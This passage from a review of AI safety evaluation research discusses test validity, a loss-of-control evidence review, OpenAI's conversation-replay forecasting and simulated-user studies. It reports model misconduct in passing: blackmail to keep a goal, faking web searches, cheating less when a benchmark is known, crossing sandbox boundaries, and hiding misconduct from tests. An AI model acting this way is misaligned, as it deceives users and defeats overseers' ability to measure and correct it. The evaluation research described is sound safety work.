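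Scenario tests with working agents largely avoid the first assumption, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider them much better. But they add that nobody has shown that these tests measure the property they are named after. They suggest running each test on models deliberately trained to behave badly. If the test doesn't catch those models, a good score on it is worthless.

Anthropic has done something close to this with its simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which caught a model deliberately trained on exploitable grading. That makes the production models' clean results more informative. A model that hides its misconduct during tests would be harder to catch, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their proposal does not solve this problem.

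### The October 2026 review

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, defined as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Because the paper mostly looks at capabilities, its verdicts are more about whether dangerous behaviour can occur than how often it does.

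Uuk and colleagues chose the studies by judgement, starting from existing surveys and adding online searches up to August 2025. They favoured influential studies and ones that explicitly discussed loss of control, and left out most blog posts and tests of a single model. They acknowledge that influential studies tend to have striking results, but note that they reached only cautious conclusions even from a selection tilted towards positive findings.

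Three of the authors rated each study on three criteria and settled differences by majority vote:

- construct validity: whether the study measures the property it claims to measure
- content validity: whether it covers all the important parts of that property
- external validity: whether the result holds outside the experiment

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" ratings made it strong, and fewer made it weak. The studies of each property were then combined, and the verdicts were checked to see how they would change with stricter or more lenient raters. In the table, goal misgeneralisation means pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is wrong elsewhere, and situational awareness means knowing and using facts about oneself and one's circumstances.

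| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter raters | With more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
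| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity.

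The 2025 blackmail study is better evidence of agency than of self-preservation. Its construct validity for agency was reasonable, since the models clearly acted on their own. For self-preservation, it was rated only "proceed with caution". The agent could keep its goal only by causing harm, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

The verdict on situational awareness already looks out of date. The review covers models up to mid-2025 and rates Needham and colleagues' study of whether models can spot tests as "insufficient", partly because the models might have recognised public test questions from their training data. In one later, tentative experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less after reading that its task was part of a benchmark, which implies that it uses facts about its situation.

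Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let an agent try to escape for real. The accidents of 2026 unintentionally provided some real-world evidence, but the review could not include them because its search had ended about a year earlier.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

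OpenAI has made the most direct measurement of whether safety results carry over to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, in its real conversations.

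Randomly chosen conversations include situations roughly in proportion to how common they are. The method therefore estimates the whole sum in the formula without anyone having to list the situations or guess their frequencies.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving prohibited content and others misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. It also compared the replays with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

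These percentages are consistent with 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the comparison may involve few cases. Even so, a collection of difficult prompts was barely better than chance at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink.

On a logarithmic scale, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than simply repeating the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, they were more accurate in 8.

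The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

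The replays did look realistic to models. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and its rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. However, the same LLM judges labelled the replies from before and after release. If they miss a kind of misconduct, it will be absent from both counts, and the forecast will still look accurate.

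When the test is applied to agents, its main weakness is tool use. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on or alter files and services, which may since have changed or disappeared. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model make up the tool results. It could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. Another model, asked to pick the real ending from a real and a simulated one, chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. But forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder than reproducing an old one's, and the successful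 forecasts have all been for chat.

Replaying old conversations can also miss rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. New abilities in a model can also create failures that no old conversation would trigger.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. By replaying these chats, they correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

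### Simulated users and a simulated home

Other studies of transfer cover only task success. They show how a simulation can mislead, but not whether agents break rules more or less often in real use.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They gave all the information at the start, rarely seemed unsure and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would push back. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the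 customer.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Its success rate with American participants was 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

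Part of the first gap may be an artefact. The researchers chose those tasks because all five attempts at each had failed, and a repeat might have gone better. The second gap is harder to explain by selection, but it is based on only three tasks. Averaged over all levels, the rates were 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans. These averages hide most of the error because the gaps partly cancel out.

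The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users were less accurate stand-ins for the second group. Changing only the model that simulated the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

Forbidden-task tests that use simulated users may have similar errors, but these studies can't show whether those errors overstate or understate rule-breaking. An angry real customer might push an agent into breaking a rule, or might notice a violation and object. The participants in both studies were also playing a part, with nothing of their own at stake.

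*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated smart home with a real one by sending the same commands to both and checking the real lights with a camera. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but in 42 of them the camera showed that the real light had not yet changed when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Once the lights had settled, all 240 trials passed. The simulator matched the settled lights but not always the lights at the first check, so any claim about its accuracy needs to state when the check took place.

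In the main comparison a fixed plan issued the commands, but the pattern was the same when an agent chose its own actions. The simulator passed all 32 of the agent's trials, while the camera recorded 12 failures. Adding a second simulator did not help, because two simulators can miss the same failures. Both passed all 120 trials that they could both judge, while the camera recorded 21 failures.

At two other sites, the researchers found no false passes among those they could check. But the cameras there could not time events to a fraction of a second, so the researchers could not have confirmed the kind of failure found in the first home.

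| Study | What it compared | Concerns | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Replayed conversations with later real ones | Safety, almost entirely in chat | Usually right about the direction of large changes, with one 21-fold error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated users with 451 people | Task success | Simulated users made the tasks easier |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Simulated users with people in four countries | Task success | Too pessimistic on the hardest tasks, too optimistic on moderate ones |
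| Zhan and colleagues | A simulated home with a real one | Task success | 42 of 240 passes failed an immediate check, and none failed a later one |

None of the four tests whether an agent that breaks a rule in a simulated company would break it in a real one.

### Ranking models and deciding to deploy

Comparing two models on the same scenarios avoids some of these problems, because a flaw in the simulation may affect both equally. But the ranking can still depend on how often the situations arise. A model that breaks fewer rules in the conflict that arises once in 100,000 sessions could still break more rules overall if it does worse on the ordinary task on which agents get stuck once in 100.

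| | Harm in the conflict | Harm when stuck | Harms per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.1% | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Model B | 30% | 0.02% | 3 + 2 = 5 |

A test that contained only the conflict would make model A look three times as safe, although it does more than twice as much harm overall. How often each situation occurs matters unless one model does better in every situation that counts, which is often not the case with real models. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenarios, Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 4.6 in the hacking exercise but crossed sandbox boundaries less often in ordinary technical work.

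A claim that a model is safe to deploy requires an estimate of the total rate of each serious harm, under the safeguards and permissions that users will have. It also requires a limit on the acceptable rate, which experiments cannot determine. At 3 harms per million sessions, an agent that handles 10 million sessions a week would cause about 30 harms a week. A company might accept that rate for wrong refunds but not for leaked medical records.

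Low limits are also very hard to verify by sampling. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of harm is below 3 per million would take about a million representative sessions with no harm. Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5, which provided far less evidence than that, did not reveal how severe its misconduct could be.

Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that errors multiply between a test and a decision. If a test loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judging, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban presents this as a rough model, not a theorem, and could not put a number on the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined. Nobody has shown that validity comes in shares that can be multiplied, so the 42% is best read as an illustration. The underlying point is still reasonable, because accurate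 judging can't make up for testing the wrong situations.

More practically, Caban proposes requiring better agreement between judges when more depends on the result. Caban measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Caban would accept 0.67 for exploratory work, but would require 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a model. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation in Caban's survey, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

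Developers could also treat a safety claim as a forecast. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, which is how they found the 21-fold error. A developer could do the same for an agent by publishing expected rates, releasing the agent first to a small group with limited permissions, and widening access only if the real rates match. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reports after release, but caution that the most severe failures may be impossible to detect or undo.
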